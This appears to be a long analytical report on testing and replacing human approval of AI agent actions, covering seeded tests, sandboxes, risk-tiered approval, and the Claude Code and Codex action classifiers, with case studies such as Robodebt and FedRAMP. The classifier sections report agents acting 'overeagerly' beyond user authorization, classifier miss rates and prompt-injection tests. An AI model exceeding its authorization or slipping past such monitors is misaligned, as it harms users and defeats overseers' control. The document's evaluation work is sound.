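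*Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes how the agency that screens American air passengers checked its own covert tests. An outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, because airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. A company should likewise have someone other than the manager's colleagues prepare the seeded invoices.

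The testing programme can also lapse almost unnoticed. GAO found that the agency had switched off threat image projection for extended periods on some new machines because of software problems, and that nearly 14% of airports reported no results in 2013. The agency agreed to collect complete data, and GAO later noted that the agency had taken steps to improve its covert tests.

### Replaying past cases and running two checks in parallel

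Seeded requests measure the catch rate but not how many real requests are bad. To find that out, the company can have a careful second reviewer check a random sample of approved payments against the invoice, the order and the delivery record, with as much time as each check needs. The reviewer may go easy on payments that a colleague has already approved, so it helps to mix in a few altered ones and see whether the reviewer finds them.

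If the reviewer checks 300 of the 4,000 payments and finds three bad ones, the estimated base rate is 1%, with an interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 8 to 116 bad payments that year. The manager refused none of them, so the replay also gives evidence about the catch rate. Even if there were only eight, a manager who normally caught a third of bad payments would miss all eight only about 4% of the time.

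A replay that finds no bad payments is less useful. The base rate could still be as high as 1%, or 40 bad payments a year, and the company wouldn't learn how the manager would handle one. At 15 minutes per payment, the replay would take 75 hours. If the company worries most about fraud, the reviewer could start with the 40 payments to new bank accounts, which would take ten hours.

Second reviewers can be wrong too, and some requests have no agreed answer. Turan reports that reviewers agreed only moderately about the risk of 125 agent actions, with a kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). It is usually clear whether an account number matches the register, but for a request to delete old files, the company might need two reviewers and a rule for settling their disagreements.

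In a parallel run, the company tests an automated check on live requests, recording its decisions without acting on them. Over 1,000 payments, the software might flag 25 that the manager approved. If an investigator finds that three of the 25 were bad, the software has caught three payments that the manager missed, but the other 22 investigations were unnecessary. The investigator should also review a sample of the payments that both approved, because the manager and the software may have made the same mistake. The manager shouldn't see the flags before deciding, or the company will be measuring how far the manager trusts the software.

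A parallel run can't show how people would behave without the approval, because during the run the clerks and suppliers still expect a manager to look at every payment.

### Removing the step at random

A company can measure the effect of the step by removing it for a randomly chosen part of the work. For example, it could let the agent pay half the invoices under $1,000 without approval, send the other half to the manager as before, and compare how many wrong payments each half contains.

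The comparison works well for common mistakes. If 5% of payments are wrong without a manager and 1% with one, the company needs about 280 payments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 4,000 payments a year, filling both groups takes about seven weeks.

It works badly for rare ones. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

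7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two error rates. To tell 0.5% from 0.4%, the company needs about 70,000 payments in each group, which would take 35 years. The manager would be preventing one wrong payment in five, which could easily be worth the cost, and a trial of reasonable length would probably find no significant difference. A company that took this as proof that the approval does nothing would be making the same mistake as one that relied on a log without refusals.

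The way the company divides the payments also affects what it learns. If the software decides payment by payment which ones the manager sees, and the clerks don't know which those are, they will probably prepare all of them with the same care. The trial then measures what the manager catches, but not whether the approval step changes how carefully the clerks work. To measure that effect, the company would have to remove the approval for whole departments and tell them in advance, as Olken told some Indonesian villages that auditors would come. But a company with six departments has only six units to compare, so one careless department could decide the result.

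Both groups also need the same later check, such as a monthly comparison with suppliers' statements. Otherwise the payments without approval may seem to have fewer errors just because nobody examined them. The company should set a total loss at which the trial stops, and limit the trial to payments it can recover. It can't run the trial where a law or contract requires every payment to be approved.

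### How often to repeat the test

Engineers face a similar problem with safety devices that are rarely needed. An emergency valve in a chemical plant may stand open for years before it has to close. If it has rusted in place, nobody notices, so the operators close it at regular intervals to check that it still works. They call this proof testing, and they don't treat years without an emergency as evidence that the valve works.

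If the valve fails at a constant rate λ and the operators test it every *T* years, repairing it when necessary, the chance that it is stuck grows from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next one. On average, then,

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* / 2

as long as λ*T* is small. A valve that fails once in 50 years has a λ of 0.02 per year. With a test every year, it will fail to close in about 1% of emergencies. With a test every six months, that falls to 0.5%.

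The same formula gives a rough idea of how often to test an approver. If a manager stops reading requests about once every five years, and a test reliably corrects this, a bad request would reach a manager who isn't reading about 10% of the time with yearly tests and 2.5% with quarterly ones.

But this is too optimistic, because people differ from valves. A valve that closes in a test will almost certainly close the next day, but a manager who catches one altered invoice may miss another an hour later, so each round of testing needs a batch of seeded requests. Attention can also fade within a single session, as it did among Anthropic's testers, and quarterly tests wouldn't reveal that. Telling a manager about a missed invoice may not improve their checking a month later, whereas operators can replace a stuck valve.

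Unlike a valve, a manager might work better because a test is coming. Tests on unpredictable dates could keep the manager alert between them, while a test every first Monday would mainly make the manager more careful on those days. The company should also test again whenever it changes the agent's model, the payment card or the approver.

### A proposal for agents in financial services

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September 2026, proposes that banks include results like these when they describe their agents. Each agent would have a standard document stating what it may do, where, with how much autonomy and under which controls. Mike Hsu formerly led the US regulator of national banks, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that sponsors the proposal.

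The draft places agents on a scale of autonomy from T0 to T4. At T2, an agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. For example, an agent filling in a loan application pauses before each change to the bank's records. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

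To claim T2, a bank needs evidence of how approvers behave, not just software with an approval button. The evidence includes how long they take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how well they did in a sample of their reviews. The draft also recommends "habituation testing", in which the bank inserts harmless but materially wrong proposals and blocks them before they take effect. If the records consistently show reflexive approval, the agent counts as T3. A bank that allows only T2 agents to prepare payments would then have to improve the reviews or reconsider the agent.

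This principle is sound, but some of the proposed evidence is weaker than the rest. The rejection rate, like the refusal rate in the manager's log, depends partly on how many proposals are bad. Approvers who know the bank watches this rate could also raise it by rejecting a harmless request now and then. Habituation tests avoid the first problem, because the bank knows which proposals are bad.

Hsu and colleagues don't set thresholds for any of these measures. They list as open questions which patterns in a log show careful review and whether habituation tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. The answers matter because a bank free to set its own threshold can pick one its approvers already meet.

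### Objections to testing approvers

Approvers may learn to recognise the tests instead of dangerous requests. Some airport screeners can tell a projected image by its odd position, and a finance manager might notice that every test invoice arrives on a Tuesday or has no earlier correspondence. To prevent this, the company can copy real requests closely, vary the tests, and ask approvers afterwards how they recognised the tests. A manager who thinks a strange invoice is "only a test" might also approve it without reporting it, so the company should tell approvers to treat every suspicious request as real.

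Testing also involves some deception, which managers may reasonably resent. The company can reduce this by telling approvers that it runs tests, without saying when, and by explaining each test soon afterwards. Thirty extra requests a year, at two minutes each, take only an hour in total.

A more serious concern is that the company might punish managers for low scores. Hsu and colleagues say that such tests need labour protections and safeguards against being misused to punish people. A low score may be the fault of whoever set the manager's workload. Managers who fear for their jobs may refuse anything unusual, which would raise the catch rate but delay many good payments. The company should therefore count mistaken refusals as well as catches.

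The hardest objection to answer is that seeded requests may test only whether the manager catches obvious errors, because test designers need cases that everyone agrees are bad, and those are often the easiest to recognise. The company can make the tests harder by copying mistakes the manager has missed before. GAO describes a similar practice at American airports, where officials may replace test images that screeners nearly always find and check whether those they often miss are unrealistically hard.

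Even so, the planted errors can only include kinds of fraud that someone has already thought of. A high score on obvious errors is therefore weak evidence that the manager would catch subtle ones. A low score is more conclusive, because a manager who misses 26 of 30 clearly altered bank accounts is unlikely to do better with well-disguised ones.

### From a test result to a decision

To decide whether to keep the approval step for the 4,000 payments, the company can combine the test result with its legal position and the size of the loss. Before the test starts, it should write down which result would lead to which decision, so that nobody can reinterpret a disappointing score.

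The break-even condition shows how many bad payments would justify the manager's time at $2 per review. A manager who catches 24 of 30 seeded requests covers that cost if one bad payment of $50,000 arrives every five years, or if about 20 bad payments of $500 arrive each year. For a manager who catches 4 of 30, the break-even point is a little over one bad payment of $50,000 a year, or 120 of $500.

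In the table, "required" means a law or contract demands the approval itself, not just a result. Before removing the step, the company should also check whether other teams rely on it and whether it makes people prepare requests more carefully.

| Test result | Is the approval required? | Loss from a bad payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded requests never reach the manager | Yes or no | Any | Repair the route, then test again |
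| The manager catches 24 of 30 | Yes | Any | Keep |
| The manager catches 24 of 30 | No | $50,000, rarely recovered | Keep, unless bad payments arrive less than once in five years |
| The manager catches 24 of 30 | No | $500 | Remove on trial, unless about 20 or more bad payments arrive each year |
| The manager catches 4 of 30 | Yes | Any | Repair, or renegotiate the contract if that is what requires it |
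| The manager catches 4 of 30 | No | $50,000, rarely recovered | Replace, but keep the approval until the new control passes the same test |
| The manager catches 4 of 30 | No | $500 | Remove on trial, or replace if a replay finds enough bad payments to pay for a better check |

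## What can take the place of approving every action?

Suppose the finance manager catches only 4 of 30 seeded requests, and no law or contract requires the approval. Before the company removes the step, it needs another way to stop bad payments or limit the losses from them. It has several options, but each does only part of what an attentive approver would do.

### Fixed limits and isolated environments

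A company can make some bad actions impossible. If the agent's bank login can't send more than $10,000 at a time, a false invoice can't lead to a single $50,000 payment. The limit also works equally well from the first request of the day to the last.

Coding agents can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps their commands from affecting other systems. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything else, such as connecting to the internet. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

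Limits cap the loss *L*, but they don't distinguish good requests from bad ones. If the agent can pay at most $10,000 at a time and $40,000 a day, a criminal who deceives it can steal at most $40,000 a day. But the agent could still pay a false invoice for $9,000. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and giving a task network access breaks the isolation.

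A person can also set the agent's limits before each run. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes how a data-privacy company called Terminal 3 pays its staff. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that lists the employee records it may use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential. The director makes one decision a month instead of one for each employee. The ceiling is base salaries plus a margin, so it would stop the agent from paying everyone twice but not from underpaying someone.

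### Approval only for high-risk actions

An organisation can also keep the approver but send them fewer requests. Amazon Web Services' guide *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends sorting actions by risk. The agent can read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people.

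IMDA lists four reasons to ask for approval: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or the user has set a personal limit, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. A rule about unusual behaviour can flag requests that a rule about amounts would miss, such as a $900 payment to a supplier whose bank account has just moved to another country.

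Sorting requests by risk keeps human judgement for those that seem to need it most, but nobody sees a bad request that is wrongly rated low-risk. Organisations disagree about which actions need approval. AWS would have a person approve even low-risk changes. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's examples, asks before it edits files, but one approval lasts for the session. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files within the project without review, because the user can inspect the edits in the project's version history. I think auto mode's rule makes sense for files with such a history, but not for a customer database without one.

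AWS warns against using a language model for the sorting if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, because that content could influence the result. It recommends fixed rules, which can also check a model's opinion if one is used. These rules are easy to write for supplier payments because they can refer to the amount, the bank account and the matching order.

The manager could also approve a pattern once, such as payments of up to $2,000 to a particular supplier. AWS accepts such standing permissions for routine work, provided each one is narrow and somebody can revoke it. It advises against them for higher-risk actions unless the approver has to renew them regularly. The manager doesn't review each payment made under the permission, so a change in the supplier's bank account should cancel it.

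### Approving a plan and checking along the way

A person can approve the agent's whole plan before it starts, which catches misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan, since a simple yes or no may be less useful for complex work.

The reviewer can't see what the agent will run into later, though, and the agent may not follow the plan. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel. The most common error was that the agent performed a different action from the one it described. In one case, the agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A reviewer who had approved the right date in the plan wouldn't have known about the wrong booking.

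The agent can therefore also stop for checks during the work, and Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model of when it should. They assume that each step has some chance of going wrong and that a mistake spoils every later step. A user who finds a problem at a checkpoint goes back to the last approved step, looks for the first mistake, explains it, and waits while the agent redoes the work. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time.

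A check partway through a task is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. As a simplified example, suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and each step succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of a mistake in the first five steps is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If there has been a mistake, a check after step five saves the 100 seconds the agent would have wasted on the last five steps, so the check saves about 41 seconds on average. A ten-second check is therefore worthwhile. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the same check saves half a second on average, and the user would do better to wait until the end.

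Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the model's checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Almost all the benefit came when the agent made its mistake early in the task, where checkpoints saved about 29% of the time. When the mistake came late, checkpoints made the task take 4.5% longer.

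The agents in the study made a mistake in six of every seven tasks, so participants had good reason to look carefully. The model also counts only time, so a wrongly booked flight counts only as the minutes needed to redo the booking. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For the supplier payments, the time to check is just before the money leaves, because the company can easily redo everything up to that point.

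### Showing approvers what an action would do

A company that asks for fewer approvals can provide more information with each request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the experiment with four approval screens, also shows which information helped. Participants stopped 45% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, 57% when the screen added the exact details of the action, and 67.5% when it also added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The best screen contained the same facts but stated their combined effect in one sentence.

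Most of the improvement therefore came from showing people more facts. The one-sentence summary added about eight percentage points after adjustment, which could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, participants stopped 23 of 30 requests both with and without the summary.

The better screens also take longer to read. At the median times in the study, 200 approvals would take about 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the best screen. The extra time is reasonable for a few important decisions, but not for every command that a coding agent runs.

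Guides differ on whether the approver should see the agent's reasoning. AWS recommends showing it, along with the data sources and the likely consequences. IMDA warns that an agent's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. In the experiment, the one-sentence summary came from a separate monitor that recorded the agent's actions and traced where each file's contents came from. I'd trust that kind of record more, but it creates a new risk that an approver will believe a wrong summary. The experiment didn't test this.

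The researchers also tested the monitor without people. When it could block actions, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 test runs instead of 52, while the number of harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. The monitor returned "unknown" when it lacked the evidence to judge an action. The paper suggests sending those cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. This looks promising because people would spend their time on requests the software can't decide.

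### Cancelling during a delay and checking afterwards

A company can also let payments go ahead after a delay unless somebody cancels them. If the agent queues each payment for 24 hours, the manager or a clerk who notices a mistake can stop the payment. The delay also gives the manager time to undo a slip.

With a cancellation window, the company loses the guarantee that somebody must act before the money leaves. If the manager is ill for a week, an approval step holds up every payment, whereas a cancellation window lets them all through. Both AWS and IMDA recommend blocking the action when no approver responds. A cancellation window is therefore a poor substitute for approving high-risk payments unless somebody is definitely watching the queue.

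Reviewing a sample of actions afterward saves more time but can't stop a bad one before it happens. Suppose a reviewer checks a random 200 of the year's 4,000 payments, spending 15 minutes on each. That takes 50 hours, compared with 133 hours for the manager's two-minute approvals. If a faulty setting has affected 40 payments, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance of including a single false invoice sent by a criminal is 5%.

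Checking a random sample of payments can deter people who expect to steal repeatedly. If a company checks 5% of invoices, an employee who sends ten false ones has about a 40% chance of having at least one checked. The company also learns how often payments are wrong. For significant decisions about people, however, the British regulator doesn't accept spot checks as meaningful human involvement.

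### How auto mode reviews actions in Claude Code

A second model can review the agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's auto mode skips this review when the agent reads or searches files, edits files within the project, or does something the user has specifically allowed. It suspends permissions broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would also skip review.

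A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In the first stage, it makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. Only flagged actions go to a second stage, which reasons about them in more detail and decides whether to block them. The classifier assesses what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete the copies on a shared server.

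The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't use them to influence the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the results because they may contain malicious instructions from outside. This partly addresses AWS's concern about untrusted content, but it also leaves the classifier with less context. For example, if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

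When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the user has to approve actions manually again, or the program stops if there is no user interface. The requests that reach the user at that point are more likely to be bad than ordinary approval requests, which should make them easier to take seriously.

### How often is auto mode wrong?

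In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases it calls "overeager", in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes auto mode far less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For instance, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

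With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might miss more of those.

When bad requests are rare, most of the alarms that software raises are false too. If 10 of 10,000 actions are bad, at these error rates auto mode would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless ones. False alarms don't wear down the classifier as they might a manager, and in the August study with paid testers its block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. A false alarm also does little harm, because the agent usually finds another route.

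Anthropic has improved the classifier since March, partly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were unusually malicious and that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

### What the flagged sessions show

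Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where a 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

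These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The comparison depends on the flagging rates, and I don't know whether they differ.

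Differences between the two groups of sessions could also make manual approval look better than it is. For example, auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, so each session may contain more actions that could go wrong. The result is encouraging for auto mode, but weaker evidence than a trial that assigned the modes at random.

### The new default and its critics

Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, but large organisations and companies that use the agent through cloud providers had to opt in, so that their administrators could review the change first. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on three plans the following week.

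The company still advises users to personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it said that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode is "arguably a regression". By its own account, auto mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip or barely read the prompts. The company has also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, that the classifier should never approve. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

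The day after the August announcement, software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in content the agent reads.

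Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test this. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result is stronger evidence that the models resist attacks than that the classifier stops them. It also doesn't rule out that kinds of attack the testers didn't try would succeed.

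Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. The strongest argument for combining the substitutes is that a classifier reduces the number of dangerous actions that go through, while limits on access reduce the harm each one can do.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes it as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. The agent still works inside its sandbox, but a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether it may act outside it.

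| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reading, searching, edits within the project and specific actions the user has allowed | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules already allow |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When it stops the agent | Three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
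| What happens then | Manual approval returns | The agent's current turn ends |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The miss rates come from different tests, so they don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. In Trajectory Labs' test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access to the computer. This suggests the sandbox and the reviewer together stopped a good share of the attacks, although OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon afterwards.

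Of the 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot that went beyond the sandbox, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. They reasonably present this as a measure of convenience. But users approve many requests without reading them, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%.

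A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers this approval but can still refuse if the organisation's policy doesn't allow an exception. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, since testers found ways to mislead it, and that it isn't designed to detect a model that deliberately hides its aims.

OpenAI's documentation also recommends changing the sandbox's boundary if too many ordinary actions need review, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. This advice applies to human approvers too. A finance manager who approves the same $40 subscription every month could set a rule for it.

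### Combining the substitutes

For the 4,000 supplier payments, the company could let the agent pay an invoice on its own if it is under $10,000, matches an order and a delivery record, and is paid to a known account. Suppose this leaves 300 payments for the manager, including the 40 to new accounts. At ten minutes each, they take 50 hours a year. A second person spends 50 hours checking a random 200 of the other 3,700 payments. The total is 100 hours, compared with 133 for the current approvals, and the manager has time to open the invoices and call suppliers.

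Nobody looks at most of the payments before the money leaves, so for those the company depends on the matching software and the bank limit. The company should send seeded requests through the whole process before it relies on the new arrangement. If the manager still catches only 4 of 30 seeded requests with ten minutes for each, lack of time wasn't the main problem.

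## What happened where organisations removed approvals or brought them back?

Before the company lets its agent pay most invoices without the manager's approval, it can look at how similar changes turned out elsewhere. A government in Australia automated a human check with terrible results, while software firms and American agencies have dropped or loosened approvals without any comparable disaster so far. The cases differ in many ways, but a useful question in each is whether anyone knew beforehand what the step did.

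### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services used to look for overpaid welfare benefits by comparing the income people had declared with the tax office's records. A mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Each year the department picked about 20,000 files where an overpayment looked most likely, and a compliance officer checked each one and made inquiries, such as contacting the recipient or an employer.

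In 2015 the department began a scheme, now called Robodebt, that replaced much of this work with a calculation. According to Services Australia, which now runs these payments, the department calculated some debts by averaging income when a recipient's reported income differed from the tax data and nobody had explained the difference. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the department removed people from the process because it wanted to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as it usually made in a year.

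Averaging gives the wrong result when someone's income changes during the year. Suppose a student earns $1,200 a fortnight from July to December, then stops working and receives a benefit from January to June. The tax office records only the annual total of $15,600, which averages $600 over 26 fortnights. The student therefore seems to have hidden $600 a fortnight while on the benefit, even though they reported their income correctly. An officer who asked the employer when the job ended would have found no debt. An expert witness to the inquiry into the scheme wrote on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and others without standard full-time hours.

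The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was both inaccurate and unlawful. These faults had separate causes. The results were inaccurate because officers no longer made inquiries, and the method that replaced those inquiries was unlawful. An approval step would have fixed neither fault. If an officer had looked at the student's $600 and clicked "Approve", the debt would still have been wrong and unlawful. If parliament had made averaging lawful, the calculation would still have given the student income they didn't have.

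The larger number of cases probably made the errors worse. Officers had concentrated on the files with the strongest signs of overpayment. The scheme handled as many cases in a week as they had in a year, so it had to include files with weaker signs. The share of people who owed nothing therefore probably rose just as the department stopped checking.

People in government knew about the legal problem early on. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services in January and February 2015 that the law might have to change. A document the responsible minister signed that February also mentioned this possibility. But the Cabinet proposal didn't disclose that the department intended to use averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the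 government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." His summary is right only if the human does what the compliance officers did. The Commission's own recommendations for automated decisions were more specific. People should have a clear way to get a decision reviewed and a plain explanation of how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms.

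### Do outside approvals make software changes safer?

The evidence on software points the other way. DORA, the research programme on software delivery, surveys people who build and run software and groups their teams by performance. *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of work and data from over 31,000 professionals. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, the best teams deliver a finished change in under an hour and less than 15% of their changes fail, while the worst take months and 46% to 60% of theirs fail.

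The 2019 survey found that delivery performance was worse where a change needed approval from an outside board or a senior employee (Cambridge Network, 2019). *Accelerate*, an earlier book from the same research, reports that teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. The book concludes that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

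The finding about speed is easy to believe, because a team that has to wait for a weekly meeting will deliver more slowly. The finding about failures is harder to interpret, because firms with fragile systems or a history of outages have more reason to want an approval board. Suppose a board cuts the failure rate for changes to an old banking system from 30% to 20%, and changes to newer systems without a board also fail 20% of the time. A survey would show no link between boards and failures, even though the board prevents a third of the failed changes to the old system.

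These are also survey answers, and people may remember or count failures differently. A broken button and a week-long outage count equally in a failure rate, so the rate would barely change if a board stopped one disaster every ten years. A firm may also use outside approval to prevent fraud by its own programmers, which the failure rate doesn't measure.

The survey somewhat weakens the argument that boards make changes safer. If boards stopped a large share of bad changes, we would expect some sign of it in the data, unless the firms that use boards have much riskier systems. The British financial regulator also found that some boards rejected nothing in a year. Together, these findings are a good reason to test a particular board, but not enough to abolish it.

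DORA (2019) recommends that colleagues review changes during development, with automated tests to detect and correct problems early. Under this advice, a second person still approves each change, but that person works on the same software and sees the change while it is easy to fix. The comparison is therefore mostly between two kinds of approver, and we can learn little from it about what happens when nobody reviews the change.

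### American agencies give up prior approval

FedRAMP, a US government programme, certifies the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. According to the National Law Review, its earlier process required providers to give the responsible official 30 days' notice and ask for approval before making a "significant change", such as adding new technology or removing a security control. When FedRAMP proposed dropping this requirement, it said officials should concentrate on their overall risk "instead of redundant reviews of complex engineering decisions".

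FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) announced that providers could generally notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking permission. It described the old rule as one of the largest incentives for providers to build separate versions of their services for the government. A provider with thousands of other customers wouldn't want to hold back an improvement for all of them while one agency considered it.

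The rules published in June, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), treat changes differently according to their size.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
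| Transformative | Training an AI feature on federal customers' data | Notify 30 and 10 business days before starting, then again after finishing and after checking the change |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different class | Get a new assessment |

Agencies now get about six weeks' notice of a transformative change, up from 30 days under the old process. If the agency's official never reads the notice, the change goes ahead, whereas previously the provider had to wait for an answer. An official who objects can still raise the matter or reconsider whether the agency should use the service, but has to act before the deadline.

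A human may still approve changes, but at the provider. Each notice must include an approver's name and title, the reason for the change and an analysis of its effect on the business or on security. Providers must also keep records of how they classified their changes, because a provider could avoid giving six weeks' notice by calling a transformative change adaptive. FedRAMP can require advance approval again if it puts a provider under a formal corrective plan.

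Providers could adopt the rules from July 2026. Those already certified must follow them from January 2027, with a grace period until June for those certified under the older "Rev5" route. FedRAMP wanted most Rev5 providers to switch by the end of 2026, but their switching would only show that they like the new process. FedRAMP would have to compare security problems before and after the switch to learn whether the agencies' reviews were redundant, and most providers haven't used the new rules for long enough to make that comparison.

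### GitHub lets teams skip an approval

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, proposes changes to a project's code, which projects often test with automated workflows. GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor, so these workflows don't run until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets a project's administrators turn this approval off. Approval is still required by default.

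According to the announcement, a workflow may have access to passwords, tokens or permission to change the project, so running it on code that nobody has read could expose them. The announcement also notes that while the workflow waits for approval, neither the agent nor the developer knows whether the code passes its tests.

An administrator can therefore judge what this approval protects by checking what the workflows can access, without counting refusals. If the workflows can't read secrets or change anything, skipping the approval adds little risk. If they have the password to a live database, one bad proposal could do a lot of damage, and the administrator should restrict their access before switching the approval off. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the agent's code, because the setting covers only the workflows that run on it.

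In June, GitHub loosened a restriction by adding an approval step. Proposals created by its automation account can now run a project's workflows once a user approves them, according to an entry in GitHub's *actions Archives* (2026). An approval step can therefore give an automated system more freedom if the alternative is to block it entirely.

GitHub's announcements give no figures on how often people refused to run a workflow, or on what happened in projects that stopped requiring approval. The case shows how to decide whether to keep an approval based on what it protects, but it doesn't show whether administrators make that decision well.

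### Did Amazon add a sign-off rule?

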